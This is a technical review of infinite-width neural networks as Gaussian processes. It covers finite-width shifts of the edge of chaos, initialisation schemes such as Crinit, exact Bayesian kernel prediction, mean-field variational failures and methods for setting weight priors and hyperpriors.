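The plain ReLU is an exception to the theorem. In every layer, there is a positive probability that all its units are inactive, so as depth grows without limit the output eventually becomes zero, and no finite exponent exists. At width 64 this probability is about 5 × 10^−20 per layer, so the exception has no practical effect at ordinary depths.

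Kogler and colleagues propose Lyapunov initialisation, which picks the weight scale so that λ = 0. They trained networks with 100 layers of width 10 and slope 0.1 on MNIST, using 100 random seeds per method. Their methods did much better than Glorot and Bengio's rule, He scaling and the standard scaling for orthogonal weights, which are random rotations instead of independent Gaussians. Each run either failed to train or scored above about 85%, and a better initial scale mainly raised the proportion that trained.

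In a harder test, they fitted a polynomial of degree 5 with 60 layers of width 2. Under He scaling, the initial function was practically zero and the squared error stayed at about 3.2 for all 10,000 steps. Gaussian weights with λ = 0 reduced the error to 0.63, but orthogonal weights with their standard scale did about as well, at 0.60. A variant that draws several initialisations and keeps the one whose output norm is closest to 1 reached 0.22 with Gaussian weights and 0.10 with orthogonal ones. In a Bayesian network, selecting draws this way would replace the prior with one under which the weights are no longer independent.

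### Two inputs and the edge of chaos

Caesar extends the analysis from one input to the distance between two nearby inputs, which determines the edge of chaos. At infinite width, each layer multiplies the squared distance by χ₁. At finite width the factor is random, so the logarithm of the squared distance performs a random walk, with an average step of

```
log χ₁ + a₁/N
```

The constant a₁ is negative and depends on the activation function. For the ReLU it is −5/2, the same as for the variance of a single input. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05 it is −1.68, so the distance shrinks in a typical network on the infinite-width edge of chaos, where χ₁ = 1. The weight variance that keeps the distance steady is about 8/N higher than its infinite-width value of 1.76. At width 64 it is about 1.88 by the formula and about 1.90 in simulations.

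Gradients follow the same random walk. Backpropagation multiplies by the transpose of the matrix that carries small differences forward. The two matrices have the same singular values, so they stretch random vectors by factors with the same distribution. In tanh networks of width 64 on the infinite-width edge, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output, compared with 0.83 times on the corrected edge.

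Earlier work disagreed about whether finite width moves the edge of chaos. Calculations by Grosvenor and Jefferson and by Terin found no shift at order 1/N, while simulations by Tamai and colleagues and others put the transition at a larger weight variance. Caesar attributes the conflict to the difference between mean and typical values. The calculations average over networks, including rare ones in which the distance between two inputs' activations grows enough to dominate the average. The simulations follow single networks, where the distance usually shrinks.

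For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05 and χ₁ = 1, the typical squared distance shrinks at about 1.7/N per layer, but its mean grows at an estimated 0.3/N. The mean is therefore steady at a weight variance slightly below the infinite-width edge, and the typical value is steady at one above it. The calculations also expand in powers of L/N, so a shift of order 1/N in the critical point appears as a small correction to the kernel and becomes visible as a shift only when the depth is comparable to the width. For the ReLU without biases, the mean is steady at exactly σ_w² = 2 at every width.

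The correction does not stop correlations from rising in deep ReLU networks, because without biases the weight variance affects only the scale of the function. As correlations rise, the outputs carry less information about how similar the inputs were, and finite width makes this loss worse. Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs, from nearly identical to uncorrelated, through random networks and measured how much information a pair's output similarity gave about its input similarity. With 40 layers of width 64, it gave about 0.8 bits per pair for tanh networks with small signals and 0.36 bits for ReLU networks. At width 512 the figures were 2.0 and 1.2. For tanh, the information depended only on the ratio of width to depth, N/L, which sets how much noise the random factors accumulate.

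### Does the correction help training?

Caesar turned the theory into an initialisation rule called Crinit. For tanh, it uses the depth to choose a point on the edge of chaos, shifts the weight variance by the 1/N correction, and scales the first layer so that the signal starts at its steady size. For ReLU-type networks, it also corrects the variance and, like Zhang and colleagues, uses a leaky ReLU whose slope depends on the depth.

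The test used networks of width 64 with 32 or 96 layers, without normalisation or residual connections, trained for two passes through MNIST. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over 100 networks for each rule.

| Initialisation | 32 layers | 96 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, σ_w² = 2 | 91.0 | 49.1 |
| ReLU, σ_w² = 2.082 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0 | 92.5 (21 networks that diverged left out) |
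| tanh, σ_w² = 1 | 94.4 | 71.3 |
| tanh, σ_w² = 1.016 (steady typical variance) | 94.5 | 74.4 |
| tanh, infinite-width edge of chaos | 95.1 | 89.3 |
| tanh, Crinit | 95.2 | 90.3 |

Preserving the typical variance improved the ReLU networks by one point at 32 layers and did not help at 96. In the infinite-width theory, any two inputs of the same length have a correlation of about 0.996 at 96 layers, which probably explains why rescaling was not enough. The shaped leaky ReLU keeps inputs apart, and it was the only ReLU-type network that trained. It reached 91.1% at a learning rate low enough that none of the 100 networks failed.

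For tanh, nearly all of the gain came from the choice of point on the edge and the scale of the first layer. The infinite-width edge in the table uses both without the 1/N correction, and at 96 layers its accuracy matches Crinit's to within statistical error. Caesar repeated the comparison at 32 layers with 1,000 pairs of networks and found accuracies of 95.15% with the correction and 95.14% without it, although the corrected networks needed 4% fewer steps to reach 85% training accuracy.

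A test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, gives better evidence that the shift itself is real. Caesar tuned the weight variance of the standard rules for tanh networks without biases. The best values lay on either side of 1.31, the predicted critical value at width 64, rather than near the infinite-width value of 1.

When the depth far exceeds the width, adjusting the variance is not enough for tanh either. In networks with 96 layers of width 32, Crinit reached 66% accuracy on MNIST and the infinite-width edge reached 68%, which is within the error. Keeping a typical signal from shrinking in such networks requires a weight variance so large that tanh compresses the differences between inputs too strongly. The shaped leaky ReLU avoids this conflict because its slope controls the compression separately from the scale. It reached 89% in the 78 of 100 networks that did not diverge.

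## Bayesian prediction with the deep ReLU kernel

Conditioning a Gaussian process on observations takes only linear algebra, so the kernel of a wide network gives exact Bayesian predictions without an integral over the weights. Depth can increase or decrease the prior variance by many orders of magnitude, which affects the error bars far more than the predicted values.

### Conditioning on the data

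Take n training inputs x_1, …, x_n and a vector y of targets, each equal to f(x_i) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ_ε². Let K_D be the n × n matrix of kernel values K(x_i, x_j), let k* be the vector of covariances K(x*, x_i) between a new input x* and the training inputs, and let I be the identity matrix. Under the prior, the targets and f(x*) are jointly normal, and the targets have covariance K_D + σ_ε² I. Conditioning f(x*) on y, as in the earlier example with two inputs, gives a normal distribution with

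```
mean(x*) = k*ᵀ (K_D + σ_ε² I)⁻¹ y

var(x*)  = K(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K_D + σ_ε² I)⁻¹ k*
```

The mean is a weighted sum of the targets. The variance of f(x*) is its prior variance minus a reduction due to the training inputs, and the variance of a noisy target is larger by σ_ε². Neither variance depends on the targets, so for a given kernel the error bars are the same whether the model fits the data well or badly. If the network has several outputs, they all use the same matrix inverse.

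For 50,000 training images, Lee and colleagues needed 90 to 140 seconds per layer to build the kernel matrix on 64 processors and about 200 seconds to solve the linear system.

### What a wrong prior scale does

Write the kernel as K = sK₁, where K₁ is a fixed kernel and s sets the scale. In a ReLU network without biases, changing the weight variance changes only s. Substituting into the formulas gives

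```
mean(x*) = k₁*ᵀ (K₁ + (σ_ε²/s) I)⁻¹ y

var(x*)  = s [K₁(x*, x*) − k₁*ᵀ (K₁ + (σ_ε²/s) I)⁻¹ k₁*]
```

Inside the brackets, K₁ is the kernel matrix at the training inputs. The mean depends on the noise and the scale only through their ratio λ = σ_ε²/s. The variance also has a factor of s in front.

With one training point the formulas need no matrices. Let both inputs have K₁(x, x) = 1 and let c be the correlation between them. Then

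```
mean(x*) = c y / (1 + λ)

var(x*)  = s [1 − c²/(1 + λ)]
```

The table gives the posterior mean of f, plus or minus its standard deviation, for a network with three hidden layers and no biases. The new input is perpendicular to the training input (so c = 0.605), the target is y = 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1.

| Prior variance s | λ | Prediction at the training input | Prediction at the perpendicular input |
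| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125,000 | 8 × 10^−8 | 1.00 ± 0.10 | 0.605 ± 282 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 0.599 ± 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.055 ± 0.03 |

The first row uses the standard normal prior at width 100 and a unit-length input. The mean passes almost exactly through the data point and is sensible elsewhere, but the error bar at the new input is several hundred times the size of the target. In the last row, which corresponds to σ_w² ≈ 0.3 for an input with ‖x‖² = d, the prior allows only functions close to zero, so the model treats the target as noise. Its error bars are so narrow that the observed target lies almost nine standard deviations from the prediction, even with the noise variance included.

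The probability the model assigns to held-out data can reveal a prior that is far too wide, which is hard to detect from prediction accuracy. The means in the first two rows differ by only 1%, but if the true value at the new input were 0.6, its predictive density would be about 350 times lower under the first prior than under the second.

Even when the prior variance stays at 1, the same noise variance λ smooths the posterior mean more in a deeper network. For mutually perpendicular training inputs of equal length, the part of the prior that distinguishes them has variance 1 − c_L. The posterior mean therefore reproduces a fraction (1 − c_L)/(1 − c_L + λ) of the differences between their targets and smooths away the rest as noise. With λ = 0.01, that fraction is 98% for three hidden layers, 55% for 50 and 26% for 100.

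### Image classification with the kernel

Lee and colleagues made the first large comparison between these predictions and trained networks. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and treated classification as regression, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the other nine. They predicted the class with the largest mean. Their kernel came from a fully connected network, which has no information about which pixels are neighbours.

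They tuned both methods on validation images. They tried 900 combinations of σ_w² (0.1 to 5) and σ_b² (0 to 2) for the kernel at each depth. They trained the networks on squared error with Adam, and ran about 250 random trials for each combination of training set size, depth, width and activation function. The table shows some of the ReLU results.

| Data | Training images | Network accuracy | Kernel accuracy | Best kernel: depth, σ_w², σ_b² |
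| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100 | 77.86% | 77.35% | 100, 1.79, 0.83 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.52% | 92.79% | 20, 1.45, 0.28 |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 97.71% | 97.65% | 7, 0.61, 0.07 |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 98.64% | 98.75% | 1, 0.10, 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 32.25% | 36.08% | 7, 1.28, 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 45.45% | 47.80% | 5, 2.97, 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 53.13% | 55.66% | 3, 3.31, 1.86 |

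With 50,000 MNIST training images, the kernel's lead is 11 of the 10,000 test images, which is probably too few to show which method is better. On CIFAR-10 the lead is 2 to 4 percentage points at every training set size in the table. The comparison covers only fully connected models, and convolutional networks were far more accurate on both datasets even at the time.

As the networks became wider, their accuracy approached the kernel's, and the widest networks usually generalised best. Lee and colleagues also grouped test images by the variance the kernel assigned to them and found that groups with higher predicted variance had larger errors. This correlation is useful for deciding which predictions to distrust, but it would remain even if s were badly wrong, because s scales all the variances together.

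### Why the best weight variance is often far from 2

Lee and colleagues found that test accuracy over the grid of weight and bias variances was highest near the critical line, σ_w² = 2 for the ReLU, and fell off faster on either side for deeper kernels. Yet the best kernels had σ_w² = 0.10 for 50,000 MNIST images and σ_w² = 3.31 for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.

The small noise variance explains much of this. Lee and colleagues set it to 10^−10 and raised it only when the matrix computation failed. With such a small λ, the overall scale of the kernel has almost no effect on the mean, so a search for the best accuracy barely constrains the prior variance. The kernel selected for CIFAR-10 has a prior standard deviation of about 5.8 at an input with ‖x‖² = d, whereas the targets have a standard deviation of 0.3.

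The search does select the shape of the kernel, which depends on the weight and bias variances together. The kernel selected for MNIST has a large bias variance and a small weight variance, so outputs at two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.991. The differences between such outputs still have a variance of about 0.009, nearly 10^8 times the noise variance, which keeps the kernel from being effectively degenerate. The part the outputs share acts like an unknown constant, which a few training images are enough to determine.

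In a deep kernel these differences can become too small for the computer to represent. Lee and colleagues point out that the kernel contains information about the data only through its distance from its infinite-depth limit. With biases and σ_w² = 1, that distance at least halves in every layer. After 50 layers it is below 10^−15, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, and after 100 layers rounding erases it entirely. At σ_w² = 1.79, the value that performed best at 100 layers, the distance after 100 layers is of order 10^−6.

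Above σ_w² = 2, the correlations approach 1 slowly and the growing scale should not affect the predictive mean, so this argument does not explain a loss of accuracy there. Part of the loss may be numerical, because Lee and colleagues read the kernel from a table that stopped at a variance of 100, and the variance in a 50-layer network with σ_w² = 3 exceeds that limit by a factor of millions.

### Sampling the posterior of a finite network

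Adam finds a single setting of the weights, so comparing the kernel with trained networks does not show whether a Bayesian network would agree with it. To test this, Matthews and colleagues sampled the posterior of ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 50 units and compared the results with exact predictions from the matching Gaussian process. They sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo combined with a second method.

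| Dataset | Training points | Input dimension | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small regression | 3 | 1 | very close |
| Small XOR | 4 | 2 | very close |
| Targets from a random network | 10 | 4 | close |
| Snelson (a standard test curve) | 100 | 1 | very close |
| Smooth XOR | 100 | 2 | close |
| Yacht resistance | 100 | 6 | poor |

On the small XOR problem, the posterior means of the network and the Gaussian process differed by 0.064 on average. Their log marginal likelihoods (the log of the probability each model assigns to the training data) agreed to within 1, a negligible difference for choosing between models. Matthews and colleagues concluded that some published experiments with Bayesian networks would have given nearly the same results with a Gaussian process, using much less computation. On the Snelson data, sampling the network took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while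 the Gaussian process took seconds.

On the yacht data, where the task is to predict the drag on a hull from six measurements, the network assigned clearly higher probability to the 208 test points than the Gaussian process did. If anything, the test favoured the Gaussian process, because for the three larger datasets Matthews and colleagues chose the noise, weight and bias variances that maximised its marginal likelihood and then used the same values in the network.

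Width may be part of the reason, because a finite network's output variance is random (without biases, three layers of 50 units give a kurtosis of 4.0). Data can therefore shift the network's scale, whereas the Gaussian process's scale stays fixed. Matthews and colleagues note that yacht has the most input dimensions of the six datasets, and they warn against extrapolating the close agreement on the other datasets to larger problems.

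### The posterior converges too

The proof by Hron and colleagues that the posterior converges along with the prior is short. The posterior average of any quantity h is a ratio of two prior averages:

```
E[h(f) | D] = E[h(f) ℓ(f)] / E[ℓ(f)]
```

Here ℓ is the likelihood as a function of the network's outputs at the training inputs. If h and ℓ are bounded and continuous, both averages converge because the prior does, and their ratio converges as long as the limiting denominator is positive. The Gaussian-noise and softmax likelihoods both satisfy the conditions on ℓ. With softmax, the limit is a Gaussian process conditioned on non-Gaussian observations, so the closed-form regression formulas don't apply.

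The posterior mean and variance need an additional condition, because f and f² are unbounded. Their averages under the prior must converge as well.

Hron and colleagues checked the theorem with rejection sampling, which gives exact rather than approximate posterior samples. They drew two million networks from the prior at each of four widths and kept each draw with a probability that depended on how well it fitted a small dataset. The networks had three hidden layers and used the error function as their activation. The number of draws kept ranged from 3,187 at width 1 to 8,596 at width 1,000. As the width grew, the posterior mean and variance approached those of the Gaussian process and became indistinguishable from them.

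The theorem assumes a fixed dataset as the width grows. Hron and colleagues also found that, in this limit, the posterior of each individual parameter except the output layer's bias converges to its prior. As in the earlier example without ReLUs, the function still fits the data because of weak dependencies between the weights.

### Variational posteriors can ignore the data

The most common cheap approximation throws those dependencies away. Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own independent Gaussian and chooses their means and variances to maximise

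```
(average log likelihood) − KL(Q, P)
```

where Q is the approximation, P is the prior, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far Q has moved from P.

The example without ReLUs shows the difficulty. With N hidden units, the network is f(x) = (1/√N) Σ u_j w_j x, where all weights have prior variance 1. Suppose a slope of β fits the data.

- If u_j and w_j may depend on each other, a correlation of β/√N in each of the N pairs gives an average slope of β. The total divergence is about β²/2 at any width.
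- If they must be independent, the means have to do the work, and their products must add up to β√N. The divergence is then at least |β|√N.

For β = 1 and N = 10,000, the penalties are 0.5 and 100. Fitting the data improves the log likelihood by an amount that does not grow with the width, so beyond some width the optimal independent approximation stays near the prior instead of fitting the data.

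Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved a general version. For networks of any depth with Gaussian noise and an odd Lipschitz activation function (φ(−z) = −φ(z)), the optimal mean-field predictions converge to the prior predictive distribution as the width grows. Their proof first uses the fact that the optimum must score at least as well as the prior, which caps the divergence at a value that doesn't depend on the width. They then show that, for a fixed divergence, the predicted mean can differ from the prior mean by at most a constant times 1/√N.

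Their guarantee holds only when the width grows faster than n^(L+1), which is 10^8 for n = 100 data points and L = 3 hidden layers. In practice the failure occurs at much smaller widths. In one experiment with a single hidden layer and targets of −1 and 1, the predicted mean was within about 0.01 of zero once the width passed 1,000.

The theorem fails for the ReLU, which is not odd. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the optimal mean-field ReLU network does not approach the prior as width grows. They slightly raise the mean of every output weight, at a total divergence of only 1/2, which adds the average hidden activation E[φ(z(x))] to the predicted mean. This average is zero for odd functions but about 0.40 times the standard deviation of z(x) for the ReLU. It depends on the input only through its length, so this shift can't fit differences between inputs that differ only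 in direction.

*Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021) had suggested from a small experiment that ReLU networks also ignore the data. In the 2022 experiments, wide ReLU networks approached the prior on some datasets but not on others, though the fit got worse on all of them as the width grew. A poor result from a wide variational network is therefore only weak evidence against its prior.

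### The objection that a fixed kernel learns no features

The kernel depends on the inputs, the architecture and the variances, but not on the targets. Two images with similar representations in the random network therefore still have similar representations after training, even if their labels differ. In the infinite-width limit, only the output layer learns, and all the layers below keep the weights drawn from the prior (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026, *Lecture notes*). Feature learning, in which hidden units become selective for patterns relevant to the task, does not occur. Many researchers regard feature learning as the main reason deep networks succeed.

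How much it matters in practice depends on the architecture. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared kernels with trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.01. They found the following:

- **Fully connected networks** (three layers of 2,048 units) did worse than the kernel, even with weight decay, a large learning rate or early stopping. Averaging the predictions of several networks closed the gap.
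- **Convolutional networks without pooling** also did worse at first. Weight decay and early stopping together raised their accuracy by 10 to 15 points and put them ahead of the kernel.
- **Convolutional networks with pooling**, which average each feature over all positions in the image, beat the kernel from the start. Averaging several networks widened the lead, although better preprocessing of the images brought the kernel to within one or two points of a single network.

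The result for fully connected networks suggests that the kernel's advantage comes from averaging. A trained network is a single random function with errors left over from its initial weights, while the posterior mean averages over all functions. The result also weakens the objection for this architecture. The training set had more than ten images per hidden unit in a layer, so the networks could adapt their features, but this did not help enough to beat a fixed kernel.

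The same study compared the Bayesian kernel used here with the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks trained by gradient descent with small steps. The Bayesian kernel was usually more accurate and needed about half the memory. Both kernels take a lot of compute for pooling networks, where the kernel matrix for all of CIFAR-10 took about 1,200 GPU-hours.

Theorists have since worked out when a Bayesian network's kernel does respond to the targets. Helias and colleagues treat the kernel of the last hidden layer as a random quantity with its own posterior. Moving the kernel away from its typical value lowers the log probability in proportion to the width N, while explaining the data better raises it in proportion to the number of training points n. If n stays fixed as N grows, the decrease dominates and the kernel does not move, but if n grows in proportion to N, both effects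 matter.

In a linear network with one hidden layer, the first-order effect is a change of scale. The data multiply the first-layer kernel C by a number Q, whose typical prior value is σ_w². When the noise is negligible and the kernel matrix is invertible, their equation for the most probable Q reduces to

```
Q/σ_w² = 1 − α + αT/Q,        α = n/N,    T = yᵀ C⁻¹ y / n
```

where T is the scale that would make the targets most probable. Suppose σ_w² = 1 and the data favour a scale 100 times larger, T = 100. With one training point per 100 hidden units, Q is 1.6. With equal numbers it is 10, the geometric mean of the two scales, and with ten points per unit it is 27. A finite network can therefore partly repair a wrong prior scale by itself, as the yacht result hinted, but only if it has enough data for its width. A Gaussian process can do the same if one learns s from the data, so this kind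 of adaptation alone is not a reason to prefer the network.

Helias and colleagues also cover a more flexible theory in which each kernel entry can change separately. The correction then includes the products of the model's errors at pairs of training points. It raises the covariance between two points if the model's predictions are too low at both, and lowers it if the errors have opposite signs. Inputs with similar targets thus become more similar under the kernel, which rescaling cannot achieve.

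*Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with large-deviation theory, which calculates how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink as a system grows. It shows that whenever the targets are not all zero, the most probable kernel under the posterior differs from the infinite-width kernel at any depth, even as the width N goes to infinity. This seems to contradict Hron and colleagues, but the likelihoods differ. *Beyond NNGP* divides the outputs by √N and multiplies the log likelihood by N. For the original outputs, this is the same as keeping the noise fixed and multiplying the targets by √N. The data therefore conflict more and more with the prior as the network widens, so the kernel has to change to fit them.

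In their simulations the effect is small. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 128 units on six points of a step function and sampled its output at an input outside the training range. The modified likelihood gave a mean of 1.94 and a standard deviation of 0.187, while the ordinary one gave 1.88 and 1.98. Most of the difference in standard deviation would also occur with a fixed kernel, because the rescaling alone divides the standard deviation by √128, which turns 1.98 into 0.175. The remaining differences, about 3% in the mean and 7% in the standard deviation, combine the kernel's adaptation with sampling error.

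## Choosing a weight prior for a chosen output variance

The variance map gives the output variance that a weight prior produces. A suitable output variance is usually easier to judge than suitable weight variances, so we can choose the output variance first and solve the map for weight variances that produce it. In regression with targets scaled to variance 1, a prior output variance near 1 gives functions of about the right size.

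In classification, the output variance controls how confident a network drawn from the prior is. If there are ten classes and the outputs are independent and normal with standard deviation s, the largest output exceeds the second largest by 0.54s on average. A softmax turns a gap of Δ into odds of e^Δ between the top two classes, so the average gap corresponds to odds of 1.7 to 1 when s = 1 and 2.9 to 1 when s = 2. Three hidden layers of width 100 with standard normal weights give s = 354, so the average gap is about 190 and the softmax typically puts nearly all the probability on one class.

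### Spreading the target over the layers

Noci and colleagues call their recipe the generalised He prior. Take a ReLU network without biases, and give the weights that leave hidden layer l a variance of 2t_l²/N, so that the layer multiplies the variance by t_l². The output variance V is therefore

```
V = q_0 t_1² t_2² … t_L²
```

where q_0 is the first-layer weight variance times ‖x‖². Noci and colleagues use inputs of length 1 and a first-layer variance of 1, so q_0 = 1. Any factors whose product is V will do, and they write them as t_l² = V^(a_l/L), with shares a_l that add up to L. Equal shares with V = 1 give ordinary He scaling.

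With width 100, three hidden layers and a target variance of 4, equal shares work out as follows:

1. Each layer must multiply the variance by 4^(1/3) = 1.587.
2. The weight variance is 2 × 1.587/100 = 0.0317, a standard deviation of 0.178.
3. As a check, the variance passes through 1, 1.587, 2.52 and 4.

| Prior (input of length 1, first-layer variance 1) | Weight variances after hidden layers 1, 2, 3 | Output variance |
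| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard normal | 1, 1, 1 | 125,000 |
| He scaling | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 1 |
| Generalised He, equal shares | 0.0317, 0.0317, 0.0317 | 4 |
| Generalised He, all in the last layer | 0.02, 0.02, 0.08 | 4 |

Real inputs rarely have length 1. With ten standardised input features, ‖x‖² ≈ 10, so a first-layer weight variance of 1 would raise the output variance from 4 to 40. A first-layer variance of 1/10 brings it back to 4. The target still holds at only one input length, because doubling the input's length quadruples the output variance.

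The last two rows of the table describe the same distribution over functions, because without biases only the product of the layer variances matters. For the same reason, the exact posterior over functions depends on V but not on how the designer splits it among the layers. The split does change the size of the gradients with respect to the raw weights, which matters for a sampler that uses one step size for all weights.

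Kobialka and colleagues prove a related fact about the posterior of ReLU networks without biases. If each squared weight is divided by its prior variance, the sum over a layer has a prior mean equal to the number of weights in that layer. Conditioning on the data shifts this mean by the same amount in every layer. So if fitting the data requires larger outputs than are typical under the prior, the change cannot occur in one layer alone.

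### Adding biases

Biases add variance at every layer, so the product formula no longer applies and the full recursion has to equal the target. Keep the same network and give every bias a variance of 0.1, which makes q_0 = 1.1. With a = σ_w²/2, the condition is

```
1.1 a³ + 0.1 (1 + a + a²) = 4
```

The solution is a = 1.476, which gives a weight variance of 0.0295. Using this a instead of σ_w² = 2 changes the shape of the sampled functions as well as their size. The correlation between the outputs at two perpendicular inputs falls from 0.694 to 0.660.

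Rescaling only the output layer avoids the change of shape. At σ_w² = 2 the output variance is 1.4, so reaching 4 requires multiplying both the last layer's weight variance and the output bias variance by 4/1.4 = 2.86, which gives 0.057 and 0.286. This multiplies every sampled function by √2.86 = 1.69 and leaves all correlations unchanged. It works for any activation function because the output layer is linear.

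### How far fixed recipes go

Using σ_w² = 2 in every layer requires no decision about the target and gives an output variance of 2‖x‖²/d. The evidence for this choice comes mostly from training experiments and from the accuracy of deep kernels near the critical line. However, it ignores the units of the targets. House prices in thousands of dollars might have a variance of 10,000, so a prior output variance of 2 would be 5,000 times too small.

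Scaling the last layer puts the output in the right units with almost no extra work, as the exact calculation above shows. But it sets the variance at one input and leaves the correlations between inputs unchanged, and those correlations matter more in a deep network.

Suppose a wide network with 50 hidden layers and no biases has a prior output variance of 1, as chosen. Two perpendicular training inputs have noise-free targets of 1 and −1. At a third input perpendicular to both, the Gaussian process predicts 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.13, although the two observations differ by 2. The prior has the chosen variance, but under it, outputs at different inputs are expected to barely differ.

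### Learning the scale from the marginal likelihood

One can also let the data choose the scale by maximising the marginal likelihood p(y), the probability of the targets under the model. Write the kernel matrix at the n training inputs as sK, where K is the unscaled kernel, and assume no noise. Then

```
log p(y) = − yᵀK⁻¹y / (2s) − (n/2) log s + constant
```

The constant contains log det K and doesn't depend on s. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

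```
yᵀK⁻¹y / (2s²) − n/(2s) = 0,     so     s = yᵀK⁻¹y / n
```

The log likelihood falls to minus infinity as s goes to zero or to infinity, so this is a maximum. If the model is correct, the estimate has a relative error of about √(2/n), or 14% for 100 data points. In a network without biases, the estimate can be applied by multiplying the last layer's weight variance by s.

In the example with targets 1 and −1, the formula reduces to s = 1/(1 − c), where c is the correlation between outputs at perpendicular inputs. This gives s = 2.5 for three hidden layers and s = 83 for 50. The posterior variance at the third input is (1 + 2c)/(1 + c), which is 1.38 for three layers and 1.50 for 50. The error bars are reasonable at both depths, even with a prior variance of 83, because the learned scale compensates for the high correlations.

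The noise-free formula can fail badly on noisy data. Let two inputs have a correlation of 0.9999 and targets of 1 and 0.9. The kernel cannot easily explain a difference of 0.1 between such similar inputs, so it needs s = 25. If the noise variance is λs with λ fixed, the same derivation gives

```
s = yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y / n
```

With λ = 0.01, the estimate drops to 0.70. In practice one searches over λ numerically and computes s from this formula at each value.

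Matthews and colleagues chose the variances this way for their three larger regression datasets. The method requires solving the n × n linear system and has no closed form for classification. It also returns a best-fitting scale even when the kernel has the wrong shape, and Fortuin notes that under a misspecified prior the marginal likelihood can become meaningless and favour worse models.

### Putting a prior on the variance

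A single estimate of s ignores the remaining uncertainty about it, which is large when data are few. A prior on s, called a hyperprior, accounts for this uncertainty. The inverse-gamma distribution is convenient because the posterior of s stays in the same family. With shape α₀ and scale β₀, and with λ fixed, its posterior mean is

```
E[s | y] = (β₀ + ½ yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y) / (α₀ + n/2 − 1)
```

Setting α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 1 gives a prior mean of 1. For three hidden layers and noise-free targets of 1 and −1, the posterior mean is 1.77, between the prior mean and the marginal-likelihood estimate of 2.53. With more data, the posterior mean approaches the marginal-likelihood estimate.

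In *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Coulson and Wells give a decision-theoretic argument for a hyperprior. They consider a network with p outputs at a single input. Each output is observed with noise of variance 1, and the true outputs must be estimated with a small total squared error. Using the observations themselves as the estimates gives an average error of p, whatever the true outputs are. An estimator is minimax if its worst-case average error is the smallest possible, which here is also p. It is admissible if no other estimator is at least as good for every value of the true outputs and better for some.

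Given the conditional output variance V, the Bayesian estimate multiplies the observations by V/(1 + V). A large observation is evidence for a large V, so the estimate should shrink it less. When the weight variances are fixed, the prior probability of a large V falls too fast for the shrinkage to decrease as much as it should. Coulson and Wells prove that, at any fixed depth and width, the average error therefore exceeds p for large enough signals.

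Their remedy is to draw the output variance W from a beta-prime distribution with parameters 1 and p/2 − 2, for which

```
P(W > w) = (1 + w)^−(p/2 − 2)
```

With six outputs, W exceeds 100 about 1% of the time. The resulting estimator is minimax and admissible when p is at least 5. The construction replaces the random scale of the hidden layers with W, so the architecture does not affect the prior at that input. The theorem supports heavy-tailed hyperpriors on the output variance but does not help in choosing the correlations between inputs.

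A fixed prior may also do little harm in practice. Coulson and Wells simulated a network with five outputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and weights of variance 1. Its error was noticeably above 5 for signals of length 500. Most of that excess is probably numerical, because the simulation represented the prior by 200,000 draws of V. The largest draw is likely about 1,000, whereas a signal of that length requires a V above 4,000. A rough calculation gives a true excess near 0.01.

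A finer kind of hyperprior gives different weights different variances. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give weight k of hidden unit j the prior

```
w_jk ~ N(0, τ² λ_j² ξ_jk),        Σ_k ξ_jk = 1
```

Here τ scales a whole layer and λ_j scales one unit, while the ξ_jk divide that unit's variance among its incoming weights. The ξ_jk are random proportions that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. If they were all equal, each would be one over the number of inputs, which is the usual division by width. Unequal proportions let a few inputs strongly affect a unit while the rest have almost no effect.

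Arnstad and colleagues sampled the posteriors of networks with one hidden layer of 16 units. In a simulated regression, only five of the ten independent inputs affected the output, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With 100 training points, the root mean squared error was 2.60 under a Gaussian prior and 1.89 under the better of their two priors. With 500 points, the errors were 1.15 and 1.11.

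On a small medical classification task, their priors got 110 of 114 test cases right and the Gaussian prior got 107. With so few cases, this difference is too small to show which is better. Their priors help most clearly when data are scarce and many inputs are irrelevant. The networks had only one hidden layer, so the experiments don't test whether such priors control the growth of variance with depth.

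### Matching a chosen Gaussian process

Instead of choosing only a variance, one can choose an entire Gaussian process and adjust the weight prior until the network imitates it. Noci and colleagues cite an early version by Flam-Shepherd, Requeima and Duvenaud (2017). Arnstad and colleagues describe the later method of Tran and colleagues, from *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, as minimising a distance between the process and the network. In outline, such a method works as follows:

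1. Choose a Gaussian process whose samples look plausible for the problem, and a set of inputs at which to compare it with the network.
2. Sample functions from the process and from the network's prior.
3. Estimate the distance between the two sets of samples.
4. Change the parameters of the weight prior to reduce the distance, and repeat.

Tran and colleagues reported large gains over other priors when they sampled the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The match can only be as good as the family of weight priors allows, and that family can be restrictive. For the ReLU kernel without biases, matching can adjust only the product of the layer variances, so it changes only the output variance.

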